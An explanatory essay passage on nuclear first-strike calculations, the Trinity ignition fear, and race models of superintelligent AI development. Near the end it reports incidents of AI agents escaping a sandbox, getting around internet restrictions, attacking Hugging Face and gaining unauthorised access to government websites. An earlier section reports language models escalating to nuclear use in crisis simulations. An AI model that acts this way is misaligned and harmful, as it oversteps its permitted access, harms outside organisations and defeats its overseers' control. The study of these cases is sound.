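According to Lieber and Press, two warheads aimed at each of 200 silos would have left 42 silos intact in 1985. This matches the 54 per cent chance of one warhead destroying a silo, since both warheads would fail with probability 0.46 × 0.46, or 0.21, and 21 per cent of 200 is 42. The table repeats this calculation with newer figures. The 90 per cent figure comes from Lieber and Press's policy brief for the Belfer Center, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, and is consistent with assuming that nine missiles in ten work, instead of the traditional eight.

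| Chance that one warhead destroys a silo | Warheads per silo | Silos expected to survive, out of 200 | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | 2 | 42 | almost 0 |
| 74% | 2 | 14 | almost 0 |
| 80% | 2 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 90% | 2 | 2 | 13% |
| 90% | 3 | 0.2 | 82% |

Lieber and Press report that three warheads per silo would destroy all 200 silos. The expected number of survivors is 0.2, which rounds to zero but still means an 18 per cent chance that at least one silo survives. They get a similar result with two warheads per silo if the attacker can quickly assign other missiles to the targets of those that fail after launch. A new fuse, which corrects for aiming errors by changing the height of the explosion, would let even the smaller submarine warhead destroy all but one of the silos.

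The success of a real attack would also depend on the attacker's skill and intelligence, as Lieber and Press acknowledge, and on whether the victim launched its missiles before the warheads landed. In a study of American counterforce, Leitenberg (2026) also lists launch under attack as a constraint, along with unreliable missiles, aiming errors and fratricide among incoming warheads. Submarines can shorten the warning time by firing from close range, which raises the risk that the victim launches on a false alarm.

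Greater accuracy also lets an attacker use smaller bombs, which would kill fewer bystanders. Lieber and Press modelled attacks on five imaginary weapons sites in North Korea. Ten 455-kiloton warheads, exploding near the ground, would cause fallout that killed millions of people across the peninsula. Twenty 0.3-kiloton bombs, exploding high enough to avoid most fallout, would kill about as many people as a conventional attack if the sites were outside cities. By reducing these deaths, smaller bombs would also remove one of the attacker's reasons for restraint.

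### Finding mobile launchers

During the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Sensors have since improved a lot. Radar satellites work at night and through cloud, and many can now detect moving vehicles. Lieber and Press used a digital map of North Korea's roads to estimate how much of the network different sensors could watch.

| Sensors | Share of roads in view | Main weakness |
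|---|---|---|
| Radar satellites | 90% on average during a usable pass | Gaps of at least 24 minutes between passes |
| Four drones 80 km outside the border | 54% | Mountains and limited range |
| Four stealthy drones inside the country | 84% within five minutes' flight | Exposure to air defences |
| Both groups of drones | 97% | Other sensors must tell the inner drones where to look |

The estimate of a 24-minute gap depends on the United States and its allies sharing their satellite data. Crews could use the gaps to race their launchers between shelters, but they would need to know the satellites' orbits precisely.

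An attacker who can see 97 per cent of the roads has less than a 97 per cent chance of finding each launcher, because the crews choose where to drive and will prefer the hidden 3 per cent. Lieber and Press reply that staying there would confine the launchers to a smaller area, which other sensors could then search. The attacker would still have to distinguish launchers from ordinary trucks and hit them before they move again. Russia and China also have far more territory than North Korea in which to hide launchers, and both are improving their ability to attack satellites.

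### Tracking submarines

Historians' later findings fit the former Pacific Fleet commander's claim that the United States knew where Soviet submarines were. Seabed hydrophones sent sounds to computers on shore, which picked out possible submarines for aircraft and attack submarines to follow. The Soviet Union discovered this vulnerability in the late 1960s but needed more than a decade to develop good countermeasures. It eventually moved its missile submarines into protected waters near home. Lieber and Press call concealment a "fail deadly" strategy because a rival's breakthrough can expose a whole force almost overnight without the owner's knowledge.

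Newer ways to detect submarines include low-frequency sonar, lasers, and underwater drones that could follow a submarine for weeks. Lieber and Press think submarines are probably becoming easier to detect, though they do not claim that finding them is now easy. Navies keep their current capabilities so secret that outsiders cannot tell how much detection has improved.

Artificial intelligence could help find missile submarines mainly by sorting through sensor data. Suppose a sensor network picks up 10,000 objects, of which ten are missile submarines. A program that recognises 99 per cent of submarines and mislabels 1 per cent of everything else will flag about ten submarines and 100 false targets. If it mislabels only 0.01 per cent, it will flag about one false target, and a navy could realistically follow every object flagged.

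An attacker must also locate all the submarines at the same moment. If it can locate each of the ten 90 per cent of the time, and its failures are independent, it will know where all ten are only 35 per cent of the time. A navy could therefore be very good at tracking submarines and still be unable to promise a safe first strike.

### Whether hiding can keep up

States that fear an attack can improve their defences too. They can jam radars, build decoys, attack satellites, and keep radio messages to a minimum. If an attacker cannot tell 20 real launchers from 80 decoys, it has to hit all 100.

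Lieber and Press still expect the hunters to gain overall. Hunters tend to be richer, and they use many kinds of sensor, so blinding one kind is not enough. Some countermeasures also create new weaknesses. For example, a submarine that rarely communicates is harder to find, but an enemy can more easily cut it off from its commanders. Some problems are also slow to fix, and experts cited in the article expected China to need decades to build submarines quiet enough to survive.

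These arguments are convincing for the United States against North Korea but much weaker for two rich rivals. Lieber and Press themselves say that states with considerable resources can keep their forces safe, though at great cost. The gap between strong and weak nuclear states will probably widen, leaving the weak ones with the most to fear in a crisis.

### How good an attack has to be

If a state has 100 weapons in separate places and an attack destroys each one independently with probability 0.95, about 5 should survive. The chance that none survives is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent. The next table shows how this chance depends on the size of the arsenal.

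| Weapons attacked | Each destroyed with probability 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | almost 0 | 0.004% | 37% |

An attack on 100 weapons that is 99 per cent effective against each will probably leave at least one intact. Small arsenals are far more exposed. This fits an older argument by Fetter and Glaser, in *Counterforce Revisited* (2005), that the United States might benefit from planning such attacks only against small nuclear forces and under narrow conditions. They also warned that relying on this ability to support a more assertive foreign policy would unjustifiably raise the probability of nuclear war.

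The need for near-perfect success strongly deters a government that would attack for gain, because losing even one city would outweigh almost any prize. It deters a government that would attack out of fear less, because that government compares the 5 weapons that might survive its own strike with the 100 that might hit it if it waits. If each weapon did equal damage, the threshold for striking first would be a 5 per cent chance of being attacked, as in the earlier example. But the first few weapons to hit large cities would probably do a disproportionate share of the damage. If 5 weapons did half as much harm as 100, the threshold would be 50 per cent.

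### When failures are linked

The calculation so far assumes that each weapon's fate is independent of the others'. But submarines of the same class make similar noises, so a method that finds one may find them all. A stolen list of hiding places could expose every launcher. A fault in the attacker's guidance system could likewise send all the warheads off course in the same direction, and a single radar warning could let the victim launch everything.

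Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the attacker has found a way through the victim's concealment. If it has, the attack destroys each weapon with probability 0.999. If it has not, the probability is 0.901. The average is still 0.95, so 5 of the 100 weapons should still survive on average, but the chance that none survives rises from 0.6 per cent to about 45 per cent. If the weapons always survived or were destroyed together, there would be a 95 per cent chance that none survived and a 5 per cent chance that the attacker would face the entire arsenal.

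Linked failures can also make extra warheads useless. In the earlier example of three warheads per silo, each warhead had a 10 per cent chance of failing. If a shared design fault caused all the failures, the attack would destroy either all 200 silos or none of them, and the expected number of surviving silos would rise from 0.2 to 20.

No state has ever tried to disarm a nuclear power in this way, and testing missiles one at a time reveals little about faults that appear only in a mass attack. This uncertainty would give a cautious leader a reason not to strike. But the intended victim is uncertain too, and cannot rule out that all its submarines have become detectable at once.

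### Missile defence

A missile defence can make an inadequate first strike more promising. If the strike has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of the victim's 100 weapons, and the defence has an 80 per cent chance of stopping each missile fired in return, each weapon has only a 1 per cent chance of reaching its target. The defence raises the chance that none gets through from 0.6 to 37 per cent. The same defence would let about 20 missiles through if the victim fired all 100 before being attacked, and probably more if interceptors ran out.

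A missile defence that seems harmless to its owner may give a rival reason to fear a first strike. In 2025, President Trump ordered work on a nationwide missile defence, later called Golden Dome. Russia and China may respond by building more missiles even if the system works poorly, because they have to plan years ahead for the possibility that it will work well.

### More warheads and no treaty

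According to *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity* (Lieber and Press, 2023), China had about 350 deliverable warheads in 2023 and was on track to have about 700 within a few years. The paper also cites a US Department of Defense projection of at least 1,500 by 2035. China has a defensive reason to expand, because a larger force is harder to destroy completely if the extra warheads are on separate missiles.

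The American analysts Keith Payne and Mark Schneider (2025) see the same expansion as a reason for the United States to add weapons. In *Deterrence Requirements and Low-Cost Nuclear Upload Options*, they argue that the country, with about 1,660 deployed strategic weapons, probably cannot threaten all the new Chinese targets that matter for deterrence. They favour "uploading", or putting more warheads on existing missiles, and estimate that it would provide about 2,200 warheads. Submarine missiles could reportedly take the extra warheads within months, and land-based missiles in three to four years.

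New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. As Lieber and Press explain in the 2023 brief, the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead no matter how many weapons it could carry, so a country could deploy slightly more than 1,550 and still comply. Russia said in February 2023 that it would suspend its part in inspections, although both countries still appeared to be observing the main limits. The treaty lapsed in February 2026, leaving no binding cap on the world's two largest arsenals.

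Uploading needs no new missiles, so either country could now expand its arsenal quickly. It is also particularly destabilising, because missiles with several warheads favour whichever side attacks first. If the United States adopted Payne and Schneider's recommendation, Chinese planners would have to ask how many of the extra warheads could reach China's silos, whatever the United States intended.

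A new limit on warheads would solve only part of the problem. Lieber and Press warn in a policy brief that further cuts could be destabilising, because they leave fewer targets while the non-nuclear means of attacking them keep improving. The sensors and precision weapons that threaten nuclear forces are also essential to conventional war, so states are unlikely to give them up. Lieber and Press conclude that the United States should improve its counterforce weapons and avoid reducing its arsenal. They concede that better counterforce may provoke arms races and give the states it threatens a reason to strike first. Their advice may make sense for the United States alone, but following it would add to the fear that makes a first strike attractive to other states.

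### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Leaders in a crisis have to judge whether the other side is about to attack, and nobody can test how they do this with real leaders and weapons. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London instead had the language models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear superpowers in 21 games. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played once against a copy of itself.

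Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5 to 15 per cent risk of an accident that made them more extreme, and only the side that had the accident knew it was accidental.

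The seven scenarios included a test of alliances, a race for minerals, and a threat to a government's survival. In the scenario closest to Bostrom's "safe first strike", the models read that the opponent was preparing a massive nuclear attack, that the side that struck first would probably survive and dominate, and that hesitating meant facing "total annihilation".

Payne reports that 95 per cent of the games reached the level of tactical nuclear use or higher. That figure overstates actual use, because it includes two higher levels that are threats against cities rather than attacks. Full strategic nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a first-strike game. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated a less extreme choice. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

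The models responded very differently to the same scenario. In one first-strike game, Claude began by returning its forces to their pre-crisis positions. Its stated reasons were that its intelligence had significant gaps and that acting on a mistake could start the war it was trying to avoid. GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all its games with one. Payne notes that he cannot fully separate the deadline's effect from that of the rest of the scenario, because each deadline was tied to a particular crisis.

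The rules encouraged escalation, because the side that took the more extreme action in a turn gained territory, and enough territory won the game. The first-strike instructions also nearly determined the decision, since a government that believed all of them would have little reason to wait. Real leaders have families and cities to lose, and they can doubt their intelligence reports, consult people who disagree, and call the other side.

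Payne had no human players for comparison, but he cites Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024), who found that language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. He suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev, but also that human restraint may look stronger than it is, because no crisis between great powers has yet been severe enough to break it. His percentages come from only 21 games and cannot be used to estimate how often presidents would use nuclear weapons. They are more relevant to governments that might ask a language model for advice, since the choice of model and the wording of the problem could both change the answer.

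## The first atomic test and the fear that it would ignite the atmosphere

Besides launching first strikes meant to destroy a target, governments can endanger civilisation by taking risks that none of them wants, because they fear what a rival will do if they hold back. During the Second World War, some of the physicists working on the atomic bomb worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. The danger was not real, but if a few facts had been different, a race for the bomb could have led careful people to risk killing everyone on Earth.

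### Teller's worry

In 1941 the physicist Enrico Fermi suggested that a fission explosion could ignite fusion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Fission splits heavy nuclei, while fusion joins light ones. Edward Teller spent years trying to build a bomb that worked this way. According to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023), Teller discussed fusion at Berkeley in July 1942 with Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others, and Konopinski proposed adding tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen.

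Teller realised in 1942 that a fission bomb would create conditions like those at the centre of the sun, with temperatures higher than any in Earth's history. If the bomb could ignite deuterium, it might also ignite the nitrogen in the air or the hydrogen in the sea. Robert Oppenheimer, who headed the Los Alamos laboratory, told his superior and ordered further calculations.

Accounts differ on how worried the physicists were. In a 1991 interview, published in Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe, who led the project's theoretical division, recalled that Konopinski had shown ignition to be "incredibly impossible". Arthur Compton, another senior physicist, reportedly wanted work on the bomb to stop if there was even the slightest chance of ignition. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes him as saying it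 would be better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. Both men were speaking in hindsight, so their words are weak evidence of what they felt in 1942.

### Why the air does not burn

A fire spreads only if the burning material produces heat faster than it loses heat. Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller applied this criterion to the atmosphere in a Los Alamos report, LA-602. The report dates from August 1946, thirteen months after the first atomic test, so its reasoning may differ from the calculations that reassured Oppenheimer.

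They most feared a reaction between two nitrogen nuclei, because the other common nuclei in air are more stable. They deliberately overestimated the danger by assuming that every close collision between nitrogen nuclei would cause a reaction, that each reaction would release 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV) of energy, and that all this energy would stay where it was released.

Even so, the air would lose energy faster than it gained it. Hot nuclei pass energy to the electrons around them, and fast electrons give off radiation when nuclei deflect them. Air is so transparent to this radiation that most of it escapes instead of heating the gas. The three physicists concluded that a self-spreading chain reaction was unlikely to start, however hot the air became.

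They did find it "disquieting" that the ratio of energy lost to energy gained shrank at very high temperatures, falling below three at around 10 MeV, which is more than 100 billion degrees. But a bomb would have to heat a large volume of air to that temperature, since fast particles would otherwise carry their energy out of the hot region. Heating a sphere of air 57 metres in radius would take the complete fission of well over a thousand tonnes of material, whereas an atomic bomb needs only several kilograms. At most 1 per cent of a fission bomb's energy might go into heating the air. In a larger hot region, collisions between radiation and electrons would drain still more energy from the gas.

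The report nevertheless called further work "highly desirable", because its argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. Although their calculation had a wide margin of safety, the three physicists could not entirely rule out some less simple form of burning. They also warned that a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might still contaminate the atmosphere disastrously. In 1979, physicists at the Livermore laboratory concluded that no nuclear explosion could ignite the air or the oceans. Even if the oceans held twenty times as much deuterium as they do, igniting them would take a bomb of 20 million megatons.

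### The Trinity test

The first atomic bomb exploded in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, in the Trinity test. Fermi had jokingly taken bets on whether it would destroy only the state or the whole world. James Conant, a senior official watching the test, saw a flash so long and bright that for a moment he thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

The Trinity test showed that a bomb of that size does not ignite the air, but it is much weaker evidence that the decision to test was prudent. If the best available evidence had put the risk at 1 per cent, the test would still have had a 99 per cent chance of ending safely, and a safe result would not have made it wise to take that risk.

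### Castle Bravo

Nine years later, American weapon designers made a serious mistake in a different calculation. On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. According to Bostrom, the scientists had calculated a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. The bomb yielded 15 megatons, nearly twice the top of that range.

The designers' error was to expect that only one of the fuel's two lithium isotopes, lithium-6, would contribute to the explosion. According to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, only 40 per cent of the lithium in the fuel was lithium-6. The rest was lithium-7, which contributed more energy than the lithium-6 did.

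The historian Wellerstein (2013), in *Castle Bravo revisited*, doubts the account sometimes given that nobody had thought about lithium-7. His understanding is that the designers were unsure how well it would burn and already planned to test it by itself. They had also calculated, as a safety limit, that the yield might conceivably reach about 15 megatons, and they sent that limit to the test's organisers eleven days beforehand. So they had considered a yield that high possible but very unlikely.

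The organisers misjudged the fallout too. Wellerstein explains that an earlier hydrogen bomb test, in 1952, had produced a lot of fallout, but the wind carried it over open sea and the monitoring stations seem to have been only on islands, so many planners thought there had been very little. Castle Bravo exploded on a coral reef, which broke into heavy radioactive particles that soon fell back to Earth. The fallout spread over 7,000 square miles, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, and irradiated nearby islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The islanders and the fishermen had no say in the test. Public anger contributed to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space.

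An estimate of a tiny risk is only as reassuring as it is reliable. Suppose physicists put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that they have made a serious error, and a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe if they have. The total risk is then about 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times their estimate, and almost all of it comes from the possible error.

Castle Bravo is an imperfect guide to how likely such an error was in the atmospheric calculation. Its designers were trying to predict the bomb's yield, whereas Konopinski, Marvin and Teller chose assumptions that overstated the danger. Their conclusion would have held even if a number had been moderately wrong, unless they had also left out a process or wrongly dismissed one, as Castle Bravo's designers did with lithium-7.

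### A 1 per cent chance of ending life on Earth

Bostrom combines the two tests in a scenario he calls "Castle Bravissimo". In it, a nuclear explosion can ignite the atmosphere, physicists can miss this as easily as the designers missed the effect of lithium-7, and all life on Earth ends in 1945.

Bostrom then changes the scenario so that the physicists know about the danger. Careful calculations show a 1 per cent chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the air and oceans, and settling the question would take another ten years of study. The leaders of the American project would presumably want humanity to hold off on testing for at least those ten years, and Bostrom asks in a note why not permanently. But they would also fear that Germany was well on the way to a bomb and that Hitler would not stop for a 1 per cent risk. They might conclude that a test was worth the danger if it made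 a Nazi nuclear monopoly less likely.

If the atmosphere then caught fire, it would be an accident in the sense that nobody wanted it. Bostrom still classes the scenario as Type-2a, because his test for Type-0 is whether well-coordinated leaders would have gone ahead anyway. In this case, the leaders would probably have waited if they could have been sure Germany would wait too.

| Scenario | Risk the decision-makers see | Would they go ahead if well coordinated? | Type |
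|---|---|---|---|
| A bomb test with a known danger | 1 per cent | Probably not | 2a |
| A bomb test with an overlooked danger | Negligible | Unclear | Ambiguous |
| A physics experiment with an overlooked danger | Negligible | Probably yes | 0 |

If the physicists had overlooked the danger, the case would be hard to classify, because they would have made an honest mistake, but perhaps only because a race had pushed them into testing so soon. Bostrom's clearer example of Type-0 is a particle accelerator that unexpectedly starts converting the Earth into an exotic substance called strange matter. He admits that even this case may involve some failure of coordination, since countries compete for scientific prestige and the officials who fund research may care more about satisfying curiosity than the public does.

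The test is what the leaders would have chosen if they had had an agreement with Hitler, whether or not one was possible. The lack of any way to make or enforce such an agreement puts the world in danger. Bostrom suggests that developers racing to build superintelligent AI could face a similar choice.

### How real the German race was

American fears about Germany were reasonable at the start. According to *The Cosmos in Your Pocket* (2007), Albert Einstein mentioned the physicist Carl von Weizsäcker in his letters to President Roosevelt. Von Weizsäcker had close links to the German government and would know that a bomb was possible.

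Germany had surrendered by the time of Trinity. Many of the scientists had justified their work by the danger of a Nazi bomb, but Bostrom notes that they carried on anyway. Testing also continued in 1946, when no other country had the bomb. Before an underwater test that year, the Nobel Prize-winning physicist Percy Bridgman warned that the case for running even a slight risk of destroying the world looked very weak to an outsider. A race may therefore explain why a project begins but not why it continues. By 1945 the Americans had other reasons to go on, including the war with Japan.

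Hitler may also have taken the danger of a runaway chain reaction more seriously than the Americans expected. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, wrote that the physicist Werner Heisenberg had discussed it with Hitler. If so, the discussion may have further reduced Hitler's interest in the bomb.

### A loss that falls mostly on others

A government might accept the 1 per cent risk because it counts only its own losses. Suppose the end of the world would mean a loss of 1,000 for its country and 20,000 for humanity as a whole. Suppose also that if the government doesn't test, it expects to lose 20 to a rival that is gaining ground with other weapons and will not run the risk itself.

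For the country alone, a 1 per cent risk of losing 1,000 has an expected cost of 10, so testing is better than losing 20. For humanity, the expected cost is 1 per cent of 20,000, or 200, which is ten times the loss the country avoids by testing. The 190 that falls on other countries is the risk externality. The highest risk a government will accept is 2 per cent if it counts only its own country's loss and 0.1 per cent if it counts everyone's.

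The comparison changes if the rival's success would also affect other countries. A Nazi nuclear monopoly would have threatened far more people than just Americans. If the rest of the world's expected loss were 300, adding the first country's 20 would bring the total loss from holding back to 320, and even an impartial government would test. But if the rival would simply gain the 20 that the first country lost, humanity as a whole would gain nothing by taking the risk.

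Courts usually discourage dangerous acts by making people pay for the harm afterwards. That cannot work for a test that ignites the atmosphere, because nobody would be left to sue or pay. A charge for the risk would have to come before the test, and in the example it would be 190.

### A risk that a rival may run anyway

Even a government that cares about the rest of humanity has an incentive to test if its rival is likely to run the same risk. The physics is the same for every country, so either the first test ignites the air and ends the world, or later tests of similar bombs are safe too. Holding back therefore prevents disaster only if the rival also holds back.

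Let q be the probability that the rival will test if the first government doesn't. Restraint then lowers the risk from 1 per cent to q times 1 per cent. The table shows how much expected loss this avoids.

| Chance that the rival tests anyway (q) | Reduction in risk, in percentage points | Loss avoided, counting one country | Loss avoided, counting everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 10 | 200 |
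| 50% | 0.5 | 5 | 100 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 1 | 20 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.5 | 10 |

If restraint still means losing 20 to the rival, a government that counts only its own country's losses will test in every row. A government that counts everyone's losses will hold back when q is 50 per cent but test when it is 95 per cent, because restraint would then bring an expected loss of 20 to avoid one of only 10. (In practice, the expected loss of 20 would probably also shrink if the rival became less likely to build a bomb.) Making leaders care more about foreigners would help when q is low, but when q is high they also need a reason to believe that the rival will stop.

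Whether such a belief would be enough depends on how much a country values being the only one with the bomb. If its rival is certain to wait and has no other way to gain ground, the country's expected loss from testing is 10. A government that values a monopoly at less than 10 will wait too, so two such governments are in an assurance game, and reliable inspections could satisfy them. If each values a monopoly at more than 10, they are in a prisoner's dilemma and would also need a penalty for testing.

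The argument that a rival will test anyway is much weaker when each test carries a separate risk. Suppose that every test had an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. A government that cancelled its test would then remove almost a full percentage point of risk, even if the rival was sure to go ahead. Cancelling would not reduce the risk, however, if a successful test would have stopped the rival from testing.

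Bostrom also argues that scientists who say somebody else will make a discovery if they don't overlook their effect on when it happens, and that their work would be a waste of effort if they had no such effect. He thinks even a month's delay could matter in some cases, for example if a technology is dangerous every month until defences against it are ready. In the 1 per cent scenario, if a rival were two years behind, holding back would gain only two of the ten years needed for a definite answer. Those two years would still be valuable if early results changed the estimate of the risk, or if the rival lost the war in the meantime.

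## The race to build superintelligent AI

A race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could create the same kind of pressure as a race for the atomic bomb. In a note to his paper, Bostrom describes a leading developer that must either launch its system before it is safe or lose its lead to a rival willing to take greater risks.

Suppose the leader's system has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster if it launches now, and a 2 per cent chance after another year of safety work. During that year a less careful rival might launch first, with a 20 per cent chance of disaster. If q is the probability that the rival does so, waiting carries a risk of 20q + 2(1 − q) per cent, so it is safer than launching now only if q is below about 44 per cent. Even a developer that gives full weight to everyone's losses may therefore have a reason to race, because the danger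 may depend on who launches first. This differs from Bostrom's atomic scenario, in which the test was equally dangerous whoever carried it out.

Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, has defended its strategy as "a calculated bet", according to Lawfare. Anthropic argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others. This reasoning depends on a developer's opinion of its rivals, which may be biased. If two developers each put their own risk at 10 per cent and the other's at 20 per cent, at least one of them is wrong, but both may launch early.

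### How the race model works

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams can get ahead by neglecting safety. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability equal to that team's s and otherwise causes a disaster.

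The number µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is 0.1, a team can overtake a much more skilful rival by cutting its precautions slightly. If µ is 10, abandoning all precautions gains a team only one point on a ten-point scale.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who succeeds, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A team can have high enmity without hating anyone, for example if it expects to go bankrupt when a rival wins.

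Take two teams with µ and e both equal to 1, neither of which knows how capable it or the other is. Suppose both choose a safety level of 0.8. If one team cuts its level to 0.79, its chance of winning rises from 50 to about 51 per cent, a gain of 0.01 × 0.8, or 0.008. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, it is now one percentage point more likely to cause a disaster, a loss of 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.005. The team therefore benefits from the cut, and further cuts bring a net gain until both teams reach 0.5, where the gain and the loss are equal.

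The winner then has a 50 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If both teams had taken full precautions, each would still have won half the time, with no risk of disaster.

### Rivals, enmity and information

Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations: the teams know nobody's capability, each knows only its own, or each knows everyone's. The table applies their formulas to four examples.

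| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (µ) | Risk if they know nothing | Risk if each knows its own capability | Risk if all know everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Adding teams usually increases the danger. Each of five equally matched teams wins only 20 per cent of the time, so it has less to lose by making its own victory riskier, while a small cut in safety raises its chance of winning by as much as it would with fewer teams. The exception is when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. Then only weak teams take large risks, and the best of five teams is rarely weak. With an enmity of 0.5 and µ at 6, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1 to 0.5 per cent.

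Lower enmity reduces the risk in all three situations, but the formula for teams that know only their own capability looks unreliable when enmity is very low. With two teams, µ at 1 and enmity at zero, it still gives a risk of one in three, even though both teams would get the best possible result by taking full precautions.

Surprisingly, the risk can rise as the teams learn more about their capabilities. Suppose one team has a capability of 0.7 and the other 0.4, with µ and e at 1. If neither team knows either capability, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If each knows only its own capability, it chooses half of that number, so the stronger team wins with a level of 0.35 and the chance rises to 65 per cent. If both know everything, the stronger team chooses 0.3, which is exactly its lead, because at any higher level the weaker team could overtake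 it and would gain by doing so. The chance of disaster is then 70 per cent.

With full information and an enmity of 1, a leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows, so the closer its nearest rival is, the less careful it can be.

### Two versions of the same race

The level of enmity determines which of the two games described earlier the teams are playing. The next table gives team A's average result when both teams know nothing, µ is 1, and each can choose only full safety or a safety level of 0.8.

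| A's safety | B's safety | A's result if enmity is 1 | A's result if enmity is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.59 |

With an enmity of 1, A does better by cutting safety whatever B does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A penalty would have to exceed 0.08 to make full safety A's better choice whatever B does. If winning were worth $1 trillion, the fine would have to exceed $80 billion. With an enmity of 0.5, A does best by matching B, so the game is an assurance game. Two such developers would mainly need a way to check on each other.

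One team can also lower the risk of disaster by being more careful on its own. If both teams choose a safety level of 0.8, the risk is 20 per cent. If only A switches to full safety, B wins 68 per cent of the time and the risk falls to 13.6 per cent. When enmity is 1, switching lowers A's result from 0.40 to 0.32, so A has no selfish reason to do it, but a developer that cared about everyone else might.

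### What the model leaves out

In the model, each team makes a single choice, and the race ends with one launch. Real developers release a series of systems and can learn from small accidents before a large one. Armstrong and colleagues suggest refinements, including less precise information, levels of enmity that vary between teams, and a race that unfolds over time.

In the race model, the teams also know exactly how dangerous their systems are. Real developers disagree about this, and the most optimistic one may launch first. Bostrom calls the general problem the "unilateralist's curse". When many people share the same goals and each can act alone, one of them is likely to misjudge a step and take it. If a system is dangerous and each of five developers has an independent 20 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it safe, the chance that at least one launches it is 67 per cent. This could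 happen without rivalry, so ending the race would not remove the danger.

The finding that competitors take more risks when they know each other's capabilities is also a poor argument for secrecy once developers are trying to reach an agreement. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can get in the way of building trust. Inspectors also have to know roughly what each developer can do before they can tell whether it is keeping a promise to slow down.

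### Pauses after things went wrong

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it needs as its models become more capable. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This closely resembles the behavior of the leader in the race model, which takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks.

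OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, paused some of its work several times that year. In July a swarm of its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed testing environment. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of its training and a longer hold, until 28 August, on its largest planned run.

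In September, OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. The company says this put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* connects the pause to a series of security failures. In one, an agent got around its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service, and in another, agents gained unauthorised access to government websites. At the start of December it was unclear whether the pause had ended. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

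These decisions are evidence against the idea that competition forces developers to go ahead whatever happens. OpenAI gave up time and probably revenue while its rivals kept working. But it stopped after visible failures, and a model that breaks into other organisations' computers can bring its developer lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation, so self-interest may explain much of the restraint. A better test would be whether a developer stops when outsiders cannot see the danger and would suffer most of the harm.

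### Amodei's call to slow down

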